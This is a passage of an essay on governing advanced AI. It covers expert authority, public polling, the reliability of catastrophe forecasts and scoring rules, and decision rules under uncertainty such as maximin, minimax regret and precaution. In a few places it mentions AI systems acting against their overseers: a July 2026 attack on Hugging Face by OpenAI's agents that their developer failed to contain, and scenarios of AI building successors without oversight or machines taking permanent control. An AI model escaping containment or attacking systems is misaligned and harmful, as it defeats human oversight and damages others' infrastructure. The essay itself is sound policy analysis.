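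Officials have interests as well. A drug regulator who approves a harmful medicine faces a scandal, while patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know whom to blame, so regulators have a motive to be too cautious. The opposite bias arises when officials hope to work for the companies they regulate, or depend on those companies for information. A national legislature also cannot authorise an agency to act for people in other countries, who may face the same danger or lose the same benefits but did not vote for anyone involved.

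These are reasons to give experts only a narrow mandate with an expiry date, and they count even more heavily against experts who have been given no mandate at all. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing development. Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. That month, the philosopher Seth Lazar complained about "patrician power". The phrase fits a company that decides what the public may have, however good its intentions. It is less apt when a company asks governments to decide, unless the company also gets to write the rules.

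In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a similar request, asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By Estlund's standard they did nothing wrong, because citizens may use their knowledge to persuade a government. The petition was evidence of what some well-informed people feared, but it gave them no authority over anyone who disagreed.

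### What the public wants

Many of the people whom experts might overrule say they want restrictions. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 adults in the United States. Eighty per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules.

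The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. Sixty-four per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Five per cent wanted it as fast as possible. The 64 per cent includes both people who would accept the technology once it was proven safe and controllable and people who would never accept it, and the question did not define proof.

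Both surveys measure a general attitude. Someone can favour safety rules without endorsing a ban on training runs above a particular size, or agreeing to pay more for medicine that arrives later. Both surveys also predate the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which may have changed people's minds.

AI experts surveyed by the Pew Research Center in 2024 were more optimistic about AI than the public was, which complicates the charge that experts are imposing their fears on everybody else. Pew's comparison, published in April 2025, covered 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. More than half of each group worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. If people who work on AI made the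 decisions alone, they might well restrict it less than voters would.

So majority support does answer one form of the charge. When most people want a restriction and their representatives enact it, experts are not overriding the public. The public's support still carries weight even if some of its fears came from experts. Patients get their beliefs about surgery from surgeons, and we still count their consent, provided the surgeon hasn't misled them.

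Majority support does not answer the charge of paternalism. A helmet law is still paternalistic if 80 per cent of voters support it, and a majority can be as paternalistic as a committee of scientists. Majority support also does not satisfy critics such as Gaus, who think that coercion must be justified to each person, or answer Caplan's complaint that outnumbering people is a poor reason for giving them orders.

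A survey also cannot authorise anyone to act. If a company cites a poll to justify withholding a model, the respondents did not know they were deciding anything, and they cannot vote the company out if they dislike the result. A legislature that restricts AI at least takes public responsibility for a particular measure, which the next legislature can repeal.

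## How far forecasts of catastrophe can be trusted

A legislature considering restrictions on AI will want to know how likely a catastrophe is, but forecasters don't agree even roughly. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. At the high figure, the risk of extinction might justify a treaty to halt AI development, but at the low one it would hardly justify a register of chips.

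### Three ways to support a probability

In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic only by counting past cases, deriving it from a reliable model of how the event comes about, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They think all three methods fail for human extinction caused by AI.

To estimate the chance that a driver will crash, an insurer looks at past accidents among similar drivers, a set that statisticians call a reference class. The choice of class might shift the estimate by 20 per cent, a difference an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, pointed out that people could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals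 from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI, or would lose control of it. The choice of class also largely determines the estimated probability. Thousands of earlier inventions have caused no human extinction, while the arrival of a more capable competitor has driven many species extinct.

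Astronomers can use a tested model to estimate how often a very large asteroid should hit Earth, although nobody has seen one hit. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Data from nuclear tests, combined with physics, give the energy an impact would need to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. The frequency of impacts with that much energy gives a probability of global catastrophe that a sceptic can check step by step.

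Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a machine would need to be as capable as a person. They assume that it would need about as much as a human brain uses, and then guess how much that is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far shakier than the astronomers'. Even if the assumptions were right, we couldn't use them to predict whether people would lose control of the machine.

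Even plentiful data support a reliable forecast only if the process that produces them is stable. titotal uses a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which deadlier attacks are rarer along a regular curve, and extends the curve to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism over the next fifty years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The death tolls in the data span a factor of about a thousand, and the extrapolation extends that range by another factor of ten million. A slight bend in the curve could make the estimate a thousand times smaller. Astronomers also extrapolate, but the laws governing asteroids stay the same over the decades, while terrorists find new weapons and the police find new ways to stop them.

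The remaining basis for these forecasts is the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", a harsh but accurate description of forecasts with no other support. A forecaster can reply that their feelings have been right before, but whether that makes a new forecast more credible depends on what they were right about.

### The tournament of 2022

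The most elaborate attempt to collect forecasts of catastrophe was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The rest were "superforecasters", people who had accurately predicted political and economic events, usually over months rather than decades. Participants answered 172 questions, wrote down their reasons and argued in teams.

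The tournament's designers had warned a few months earlier, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because results come in slowly and few short-run events can stand in for distant ones. Nobody can reward a correct forecast of extinction either. For distant years the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the other participants will say. This works if thinking harder brings everyone closer to the truth, so that the truth is the best guide to other people's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that thinking harder has this effect for AI, where there is little evidence to consider.

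| Forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI, median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by AI, middle half of answers | 0.25% to 12% | nearly 0 to 1% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, median | 12% | 2.13% |

The 75th percentile of the experts' forecasts is at least a hundred times the 25th percentile of the superforecasters' forecasts. The average of the two groups would be a number that few of the forecasters believed.

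Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, discuss why so few participants changed their minds in four months of debate. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were sifting the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for support for what they already think when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. They support the second explanation by noting that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first finding could also arise without bias, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people would expect the next few years to look fairly ordinary.

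Narayanan and Kapoor read participants' written reasons and found speculation instead of quantitative models. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, and wipe out humanity by accident. The low estimates rested on speculation too. Several teams argued that an AI would have no reason to hunt down people in deserts and on remote islands. That matters because the tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. A world in which machines had taken permanent control and left 100,000 people alive would not count, so the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is for extinction alone, not existential risk as a whole.

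All of these figures are now historical. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By September 2025, the organisers could check 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that participants expected far too little progress in AI and far too much in green technology.

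AI models scored much higher than most participants had expected on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts had given these results probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 per cent respectively, and the superforecasters 9, 7 and 20 per cent. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had put the probability of this happening by then at 2.3 per cent, and the experts at 8.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

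Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual was no more accurate than either of two crude formulas, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but still no more accurate than the trend formula.

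These results weaken the advice in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that anyone who gives the numbers some credence should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. They based this advice on earlier research in which trained forecasters had beaten specialists. In the tournament, superforecasters had no general advantage over experts, and on AI they did worse. The earlier evidence is also weaker than its reputation suggests. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's research, has said that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual intelligence analyst in a well-known study from 2013 and 2014.

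For every risk the organisers examined, the correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero. Accuracy therefore couldn't show whose view of the distant future deserved more trust, which the organisers had hoped it would. Thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, so the study could have missed a modest link, and the next large batch of questions will not resolve until 2030. For now, neither people who think AI will probably kill everyone nor people who think the idea absurd can claim to be the better forecasters.

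### The forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent

Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger claim, that no track record could ever expose a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. Whether this is true depends on how organisers score forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, they lose the square of the gap between their probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A small exaggeration loses a forecaster little under either rule. Someone who gives a 1 per cent chance to an event that never happens loses about 0.01 on the logarithmic score and 0.0001 on the Brier score.

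Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability. The second does too, except that it reports 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor find that the first forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring higher with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that a systematic exaggeration of this kind is "simply empirically undetectable".

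These figures are of the right order of magnitude for this set-up, and the first is, if anything, too low. But the two forecasters are answering different questions, so luck can easily hide a small difference in ability. Tournaments normally give everyone the same questions. The two forecasters then get identical scores on every event with a true probability of 1 per cent or more, so luck on those events doesn't affect the gap between their scores.

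The calculation for shared questions is short. Write ε for the floor of 0.01. On the logarithmic score, the perfect forecaster gains an average of ε<sup>2</sup>/4 per question, or 0.000025. The difference between the two scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about ε/2, or 0.005. For a 95 per cent chance of being ahead, the average gain has to be 1.645 times its standard error, so the number of questions needed is

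(1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 108,000,

which is roughly 10 divided by ε<sup>2</sup>. If the organisers ask only about events with true probabilities below 1 per cent, the average gain rises to ε/4 and the standard deviation to half the square root of ε. The number then falls to about 1,100, or roughly 10 divided by ε. The same steps for the Brier score give similar results.

| What the two forecasters answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
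|---|---|---|
| Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| The same questions, true probabilities from 0 to 1 | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| The same questions, all true probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

Gross exaggeration would show up even sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and the true probability of each is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1 per cent had been right, the chance that none would happen would have been 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent, so the record would already be strong evidence that the forecaster's estimates were too high. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore reveal exaggeration on the scale that worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

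Much of their argument still holds. No existing tournament comes close to 100,000 questions, and the one in 2022 had 172, many of them about events that were not rare. An organiser who wanted to test people on rare events would need hundreds of independent questions about them that resolve within a few years. Most importantly, a person who did well on such a test would have shown skill at forecasting events such as dam failures and freak storms, and we would still need a reason to think that this skill extends to machines that nobody has built. The lack of a reference class makes forecasts about such machines as hard to check as they are to make, and no scoring rule can fix that.

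Narayanan and Kapoor also think the logarithmic score encourages high answers, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A person with a wide range of estimates will therefore lean towards the top of it. For example, someone might be 90 per cent confident that a risk is 1 in 10,000 but think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is really 1 in 10. The score rewards them for reporting the average, about 1 per cent, which is a hundred times the figure they consider most likely. This is less of a distortion than it sounds, since they should also be willing to bet at 1 per cent. But that figure may hide a small suspicion that the risk is much higher, and it would be better to tell a legislature about the suspicion directly.

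Molly Hickman, who helped analyse the tournament's data and later worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, defends the use of numbers. She argues that people make claims about the future anyway, and that words such as "negligible" let them avoid being proved wrong. If someone keeps giving low probabilities to AI advances that then happen, others can see this and trust them less. Numbers also show when opinion is shifting. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the forecast probability of an invasion on Metaculus rose from 34 per cent in mid-December to 70 per cent on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides.

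Her argument holds for events that we can check later, and it is a good reason to ask AI experts for many short-run forecasts. It gives less support to the probability of extinction that politicians usually quote, because no one would survive to hold a forecaster to account for an estimate that was too low, and a forecaster whose estimate was too high can always say that we were lucky.

### Who answers, and how someone asks

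Forecasters are not a random sample of informed people. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people go into AI research because they believe it can change the world, and then work among others who believe the same. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can rationally think it might end in disaster. They say that in the smaller AI safety community, giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. People who worry about extinction may also be more inclined to take up forecasting.

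The tournament provides some evidence of this. Forty-two per cent of its experts, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members often give money or careers to reducing existential risk. That might explain part of the gap between the two groups, but it doesn't show which was closer to the truth, since people may have joined the movement because they found the arguments good. Incentives can also lower estimates, because people paid to build AI have an obvious reason to think it safe.

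The wording of the question may matter more than who answers it. titotal cites a survey of 912 college graduates that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the tournament. When the institute asked for a percentage, the median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2 per cent. In a follow-up that gave no new information about AI, it first listed examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

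titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the habit of starting from whatever number comes to mind first. It could also be that asking for a percentage anchors people too high, because we rarely use percentages below 1. Experts have thought about the question more than graduates have, and may be steadier. But the tournament gave its participants a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, most of which were 5 per cent, so they had anchors as well.

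titotal also describes how careful reasoning can go wrong. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He had divided the contest into six stages and assumed a 50 per cent chance of surviving each, which multiplies to a little under 2 per cent. But a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was likely to survive the later ones too, so the chances were not independent. People often estimate AI risk in the same way, by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps, and a modest error at each step can change the result tenfold.

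### The panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent exercise that covered a wider set of dangers. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic.

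The panel estimated that if governments and companies carried on as they were, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The highest estimates were 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed instead that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, both estimates fell to 12 per cent, and none of the 24 fell below 5 per cent.

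These numbers are far higher than the tournament's, mainly because "catastrophic" here means something much milder. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues raised their financial threshold from $10 billion during pilot tests because some of the risks already do more than $10 billion of damage every year. A steep enough rise in cybercrime would count as a catastrophe on their definition, so it would be a mistake to quote their 10 per cent in an argument about the survival of civilisation.

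Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks into a high overall probability, because the risks are probably correlated and nobody asked the panel about the total. If they were independent, eighteen risks of 10 per cent would make at least one catastrophe about 85 per cent likely by 2030. The headline figures are also averages, which a few very worried people can raise considerably. If nine experts say 1 per cent and the tenth says 90 per cent, the average is nearly 10 per cent.

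Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel members specialised in AI risk and had no record as forecasters. Some had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than those who ignore it. Experts rated only their own specialities, so they may also have judged the dangers they had spent most time worrying about. The researchers could track 826 experts whom they had invited or whom colleagues had nominated. Of these, 163 took part, 79 per cent of them from Europe or North America.

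The comparison between the study's two scenarios may be its most useful part for a government. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had complained that forecasters give a probability of doom without stating what they assume people will do. We can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact assuming nobody tries to deflect it, but AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable in order to sell them. A government choosing a policy needs to know how much difference the policy would make. Saeri and colleagues at least asked about a difference, and the panel thought fairly cheap measures would nearly halve the worst risks. We can't tell from the study which measures would do this, since each expert imagined their own.

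### Errors about capability and errors about catastrophe

Experts have continued to underestimate AI since the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) compares a forecast of 14 per cent on a coding benchmark with the 33 per cent that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 achieved. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

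Experts who underestimated AI's test scores are not necessarily underestimating the danger as well. A forecast of catastrophe combines the chance that AI becomes capable enough to cause one with the chance that it then does. Surprising test scores are evidence about the first chance but provide little evidence about the second, which depends on what highly capable systems would do and how well people could control them.

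After the tournament, its organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human workers, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. (The starting figures differ from the main results because not everyone answered, and only about twenty of the experts did.) On these figures, a superforecaster who has become convinced by recent progress that such AI is coming should multiply their estimate by about four, which would still leave it well below the experts'. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the supposition and six times after it, which suggests that most of their disagreement was about what would follow if such AI arrived, rather than whether it would arrive.

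Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds about timing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster who assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive this century expected it in 2047, and the median expert in 2050. The demanding definition required AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Four years earlier, the superforecasters had been more sceptical than the experts. Their low estimates of extinction risk need revising if they relied on AI arriving late or never, but not if they relied on the difficulty of killing everyone.

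Faster progress could also reduce some dangers, for instance by helping defenders find software flaws before attackers do. The forecasters' errors about green technology show that they do not underestimate every kind of progress. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is more relevant to the second part than any test score, because it showed what AI systems did when their developer failed to contain them. But it was one incident and nobody died, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures would be catastrophic.

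### What forecasts can support

Forecasts are more useful for smaller questions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments can use predictions of what AI will be able to do, or of how it will affect jobs and military spending, because we can check these predictions and learn which forecasters to trust. They add that the question has to measure something that matters. In 2024, more than 1,300 people on Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They think such exams provide little evidence about whether AI can replace workers, let alone escape control.

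People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can also still agree on some decisions. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, although the superforecasters thought extinction from AI was about a tenth as likely as the experts did. The two groups would have given a government the same advice about whether to fund more research on AI safety, but different advice about a moratorium.

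A legislature can learn more from experts by asking how particular evidence would change their estimates. Hickman imagines two people, one who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10 per cent. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, the first might raise their estimate a thousandfold, while the second, who had expected something of the kind, would hardly change theirs. Their estimates might stay far apart, but they would have named in advance an event that both consider relevant.

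METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up, and what would happen to society, if models achieved certain results in tests of their ability to do AI research (METR 2025). Eighteen people are too few to make the estimates reliable, but the format is promising because each prediction depends on a test result that people on both sides can check.

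A law listing the capabilities that trigger a restriction works the same way. It could, for example, require stronger security once a model can carry out a specified cyberattack without help. Experts would answer questions closer to what they know: which abilities would let someone cause great harm, how to test for them, and roughly how soon they might appear.

The record of catastrophe forecasts suggests not relying on them for dates. In a July 2025 study of biological risks, the Forecasting Research Institute found that early that year AI had crossed a capability threshold that most of the experts had not expected it to reach before 2030. A government that had planned its safeguards around their forecast would have been about five years late. Tying the safeguards to a test of that capability would have required it to act at once, which is practical only if officials have written the rules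 and trained the inspectors beforehand.

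## Deciding when no probability can be trusted

A government that distrusts every forecast of catastrophe still has to decide whether to restrict AI. The usual method is to compare expected losses, which means multiplying the size of each possible loss by its probability. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if companies go ahead, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of a restriction, and r the share of the risk that the restriction removes. On average the restriction prevents a loss of p × r × L, so it is worth its cost when

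p > C / (rL).

Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the restriction (L = 1,000 and C = 1), and the restriction would halve the risk (r = 0.5). The threshold is then 1 in 500, or 0.2 per cent. These figures are invented, but they count the restriction as a serious harm. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, and we counted only those deaths, the restriction would be as bad as 8 million deaths.

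Officials might also abuse the power to restrict. If there is a 1 in 500 chance of an abuse that does 500 units of harm, this adds 1 unit of expected loss, which raises the threshold to 0.4 per cent.

Published estimates fall on both sides of these thresholds. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38 per cent, so a government that accepted that figure would restrict AI only if it ignored the danger of abuse. The AI experts' median of 3 per cent is far above both thresholds, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers close to zero.

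A range of estimates is sometimes enough to decide. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall, but even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. The same reasoning, known as breakeven analysis, favours cheap measures against an AI catastrophe. A measure that cost a hundredth as much as the restriction and removed a tenth of the risk would be worth having at any probability of catastrophe above 0.01 per cent. Breakeven analysis can't settle the case for the full restriction, because estimates of the probability fall on both sides of the threshold at which the restriction would be worth its cost.

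### Choosing by outcomes alone

The philosopher Jon Elster remarked that we could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would think of acting on the answer. People who feel the same way about forecasts of AI catastrophe need a rule based only on the possible outcomes, not their probabilities. The table shows the outcomes a government might face, with losses as negative numbers. The restriction itself causes a loss of 1, and abuse adds a loss of 500. "Regret" is the gap between an option's result and the best possible result in that situation.

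| Situation | Permit | Restrict | Regret if permitted | Regret if restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous and restriction works | −1,000 | −1 | 999 | 0 |
| AI is dangerous and restriction fails | −1,000 | −1,001 | 0 | 1 |
| AI is safe | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI is safe but officials abuse the power | 0 | −501 | 0 | 501 |

One old suggestion, the principle of insufficient reason, is to treat the situations as equally likely, but the resulting choice depends on how the situations are divided. With four situations, permitting AI loses 500 on average and restricting it loses 376, so the government restricts. If someone splits the last row into abuse by officials and abuse by a company they favour, permitting loses 400 and restricting loses 401, so the government permits, even though nothing about AI has changed. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary, because ignorance of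 the probabilities is no reason to think them equal.

Maximin picks the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result of permitting is −1,000, and the worst result of restricting is −1,001, so a government that follows maximin permits AI. This is an odd result from a rule that people associate with caution. Restricting has the lower worst result because a restriction that fails leaves society with both the catastrophe and the burden of the restriction. By the same logic, a sailor should not wear an uncomfortable life jacket, because drowning in it is slightly worse than drowning without it.

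Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smaller. The largest regret is 999 for permitting and 501 for restricting, so a government that follows this rule restricts AI. The two rules lead to different choices because maximin compares the worst row for one option with the worst row for the other, even where the choice makes almost no difference, whereas minimax regret compares the options within each row. If the catastrophe will happen whatever the government does, restricting AI adds only 1 to the loss, so its regret is 1.

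Neither result is very stable. If the government is sure that the restriction would work, the table loses the row where it fails, the worst result of restricting improves to −501, and maximin favours restriction. If abuse could lead to a permanent tyranny as bad as the catastrophe, the largest regret of restricting rises to 1,001, and minimax regret favours permission. People on both sides can therefore get the answer they want from either rule by arguing about what belongs in the table.

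Minimax regret has its own flaw, because an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the government also considers subsidising AI, which would bring a gain of 600 if AI is safe and a loss of 1,100 if it is dangerous. Adding this option raises the regret of an abused restriction from 501 to 1,101. The largest regret is 1,099 for the subsidy and still 999 for permission. The government would have restricted AI before considering the subsidy, but now it permits AI without subsidising it. It would be hard to justify to a company that its right to sell a product depends on which proposals an official happened to list.

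### Precautionary principles

Politicians and lawyers usually argue about worst cases in terms of the precautionary principle, which is a family of rules. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, distinguishes a weak version, in which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protective measures, from a strong version, in which uncertainty is itself a reason to take them. The strong version could justify a ban on AI if we cannot exclude a catastrophe.

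Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no directions at all", since every course of action carries some risk, including doing nothing. A regulator who cannot rule out that AI will kill people would have to ban it. But the ban might also kill people, by delaying a vaccine or leaving the technology to less careful developers abroad, so the principle forbids the ban too. In practice, people avoid this contradiction by noticing only some of the risks.

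The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the principle in 2006 by limiting when it applies. Sunstein reports his example of a choice between two gambles. One pays you $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, it seems foolish to take the first gamble for the sake of another $50. Gardiner took three conditions for such cases from Rawls:

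1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
2. The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to results that the chooser can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threats must be credible, so that we needn't take precautions against every disaster someone can describe.

AI meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable results if a catastrophe is a credible threat at all. The condition about gains is much harder to satisfy. A healthy, prosperous person may care little about what AI could add to their life, but to a patient with an incurable disease it may matter more than almost anything else. The cautious option in the table above doesn't even guarantee a tolerable minimum, because the restriction might fail. Gardiner's principle therefore suits a reliable restriction on a dangerous use that few people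 need, such as giving anonymous customers detailed help with pathogens. It is poorly suited to halting AI research as a whole.

*There is no core to precaution* denies that any one rule can capture what being careful means. It finds a better model in navigation, where people combine several precautionary practices that can't be ranked from weak to strong. A captain in fog, for example, might slow down, post a lookout and sound the horn. This model fits AI quite well, though it doesn't give governments a formula for deciding when to halt AI development.

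In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposes replacing the strong principle with a narrow anti-catastrophe principle for the most serious risks, alongside close attention to costs and benefits. The chapter that sets it out, *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear* (2005), suggests that regulators who face a possible catastrophe and cannot assign probabilities "might well do best to follow maximin". By 2024 he was more hesitant, and saw serious problems with maximin where removing the worst case would impose high costs, give up very large benefits or create uncertain risks of its own. A halt to AI might do all three. He ends his 2024 essay with what he calls a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists.

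### A legal duty to take precautions

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about whether the risk exists. They argue that the right to life in human rights law gives states a positive duty to protect people from threats. They also regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, and conclude that states may not wait for proof before carrying out this duty.

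The main texts behind the precautionary principle come from environmental law. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not treat scientific doubt as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". In 2011 the seabed disputes chamber of an international tribunal extended states' duty of care to cases where the science is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The European Court of Human Rights relied partly on the principle in 2009 when it ruled against Romania for failing to evaluate certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public. Druzin and colleagues compare warnings about AI with the plea "The proof, we fear, will kill us", which Vanuatu's ambassador made for small island states in the climate negotiations of 1991.

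Druzin and colleagues acknowledge several of the argument's weak points. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law. Some scholars think it applies only to the environment, and lawyers disagree about whether it requires states to act or only permits them to.

Even if the duty exists, it may not require much restriction. Romania failed to assess the danger properly or tell people about it, and a state could meet a similar duty for AI by testing models and publishing the results. The Rio Declaration mentions only cost-effective measures, so a government would still have to compare the costs of a restriction with benefits that nobody can estimate. The case for a duty to investigate AI is therefore considerably stronger than for a duty to halt it.

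### Tiny chances of vast losses

If the loss is large enough, the formula for expected losses favours restriction at almost any probability. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could set L at a billion, which lowers the threshold from 1 in 500 to 1 in 500 million. If L is infinite, any probability above zero justifies restriction. In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal suffering outweighs anything we could lose by believing.

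A common reply to Pascal's wager is that there might be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. A ban on AI likewise has some tiny chance of causing extinction, perhaps by depriving people of a defence against a future plague. Because an infinite loss is possible with or without the ban, the calculation favours neither choice. Anyone who wants to restrict AI because of a one in a billion chance of disaster needs a reason to think the restriction is more likely to prevent disaster than to cause it.

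The comparison with Pascal fails when the estimates are not tiny. Homeowners routinely insure against fires that have less than a 3 per cent chance of happening. If the chance of catastrophe is 3 per cent and a restriction halves it, the restriction is worthwhile as long as the catastrophe would be at least 67 times as bad as the restriction. If the chance is 0.38 per cent, the catastrophe would have to be at least 526 times as bad. One can believe that the deaths of eight billion people would be that bad without appealing to infinite values or counting unborn generations.

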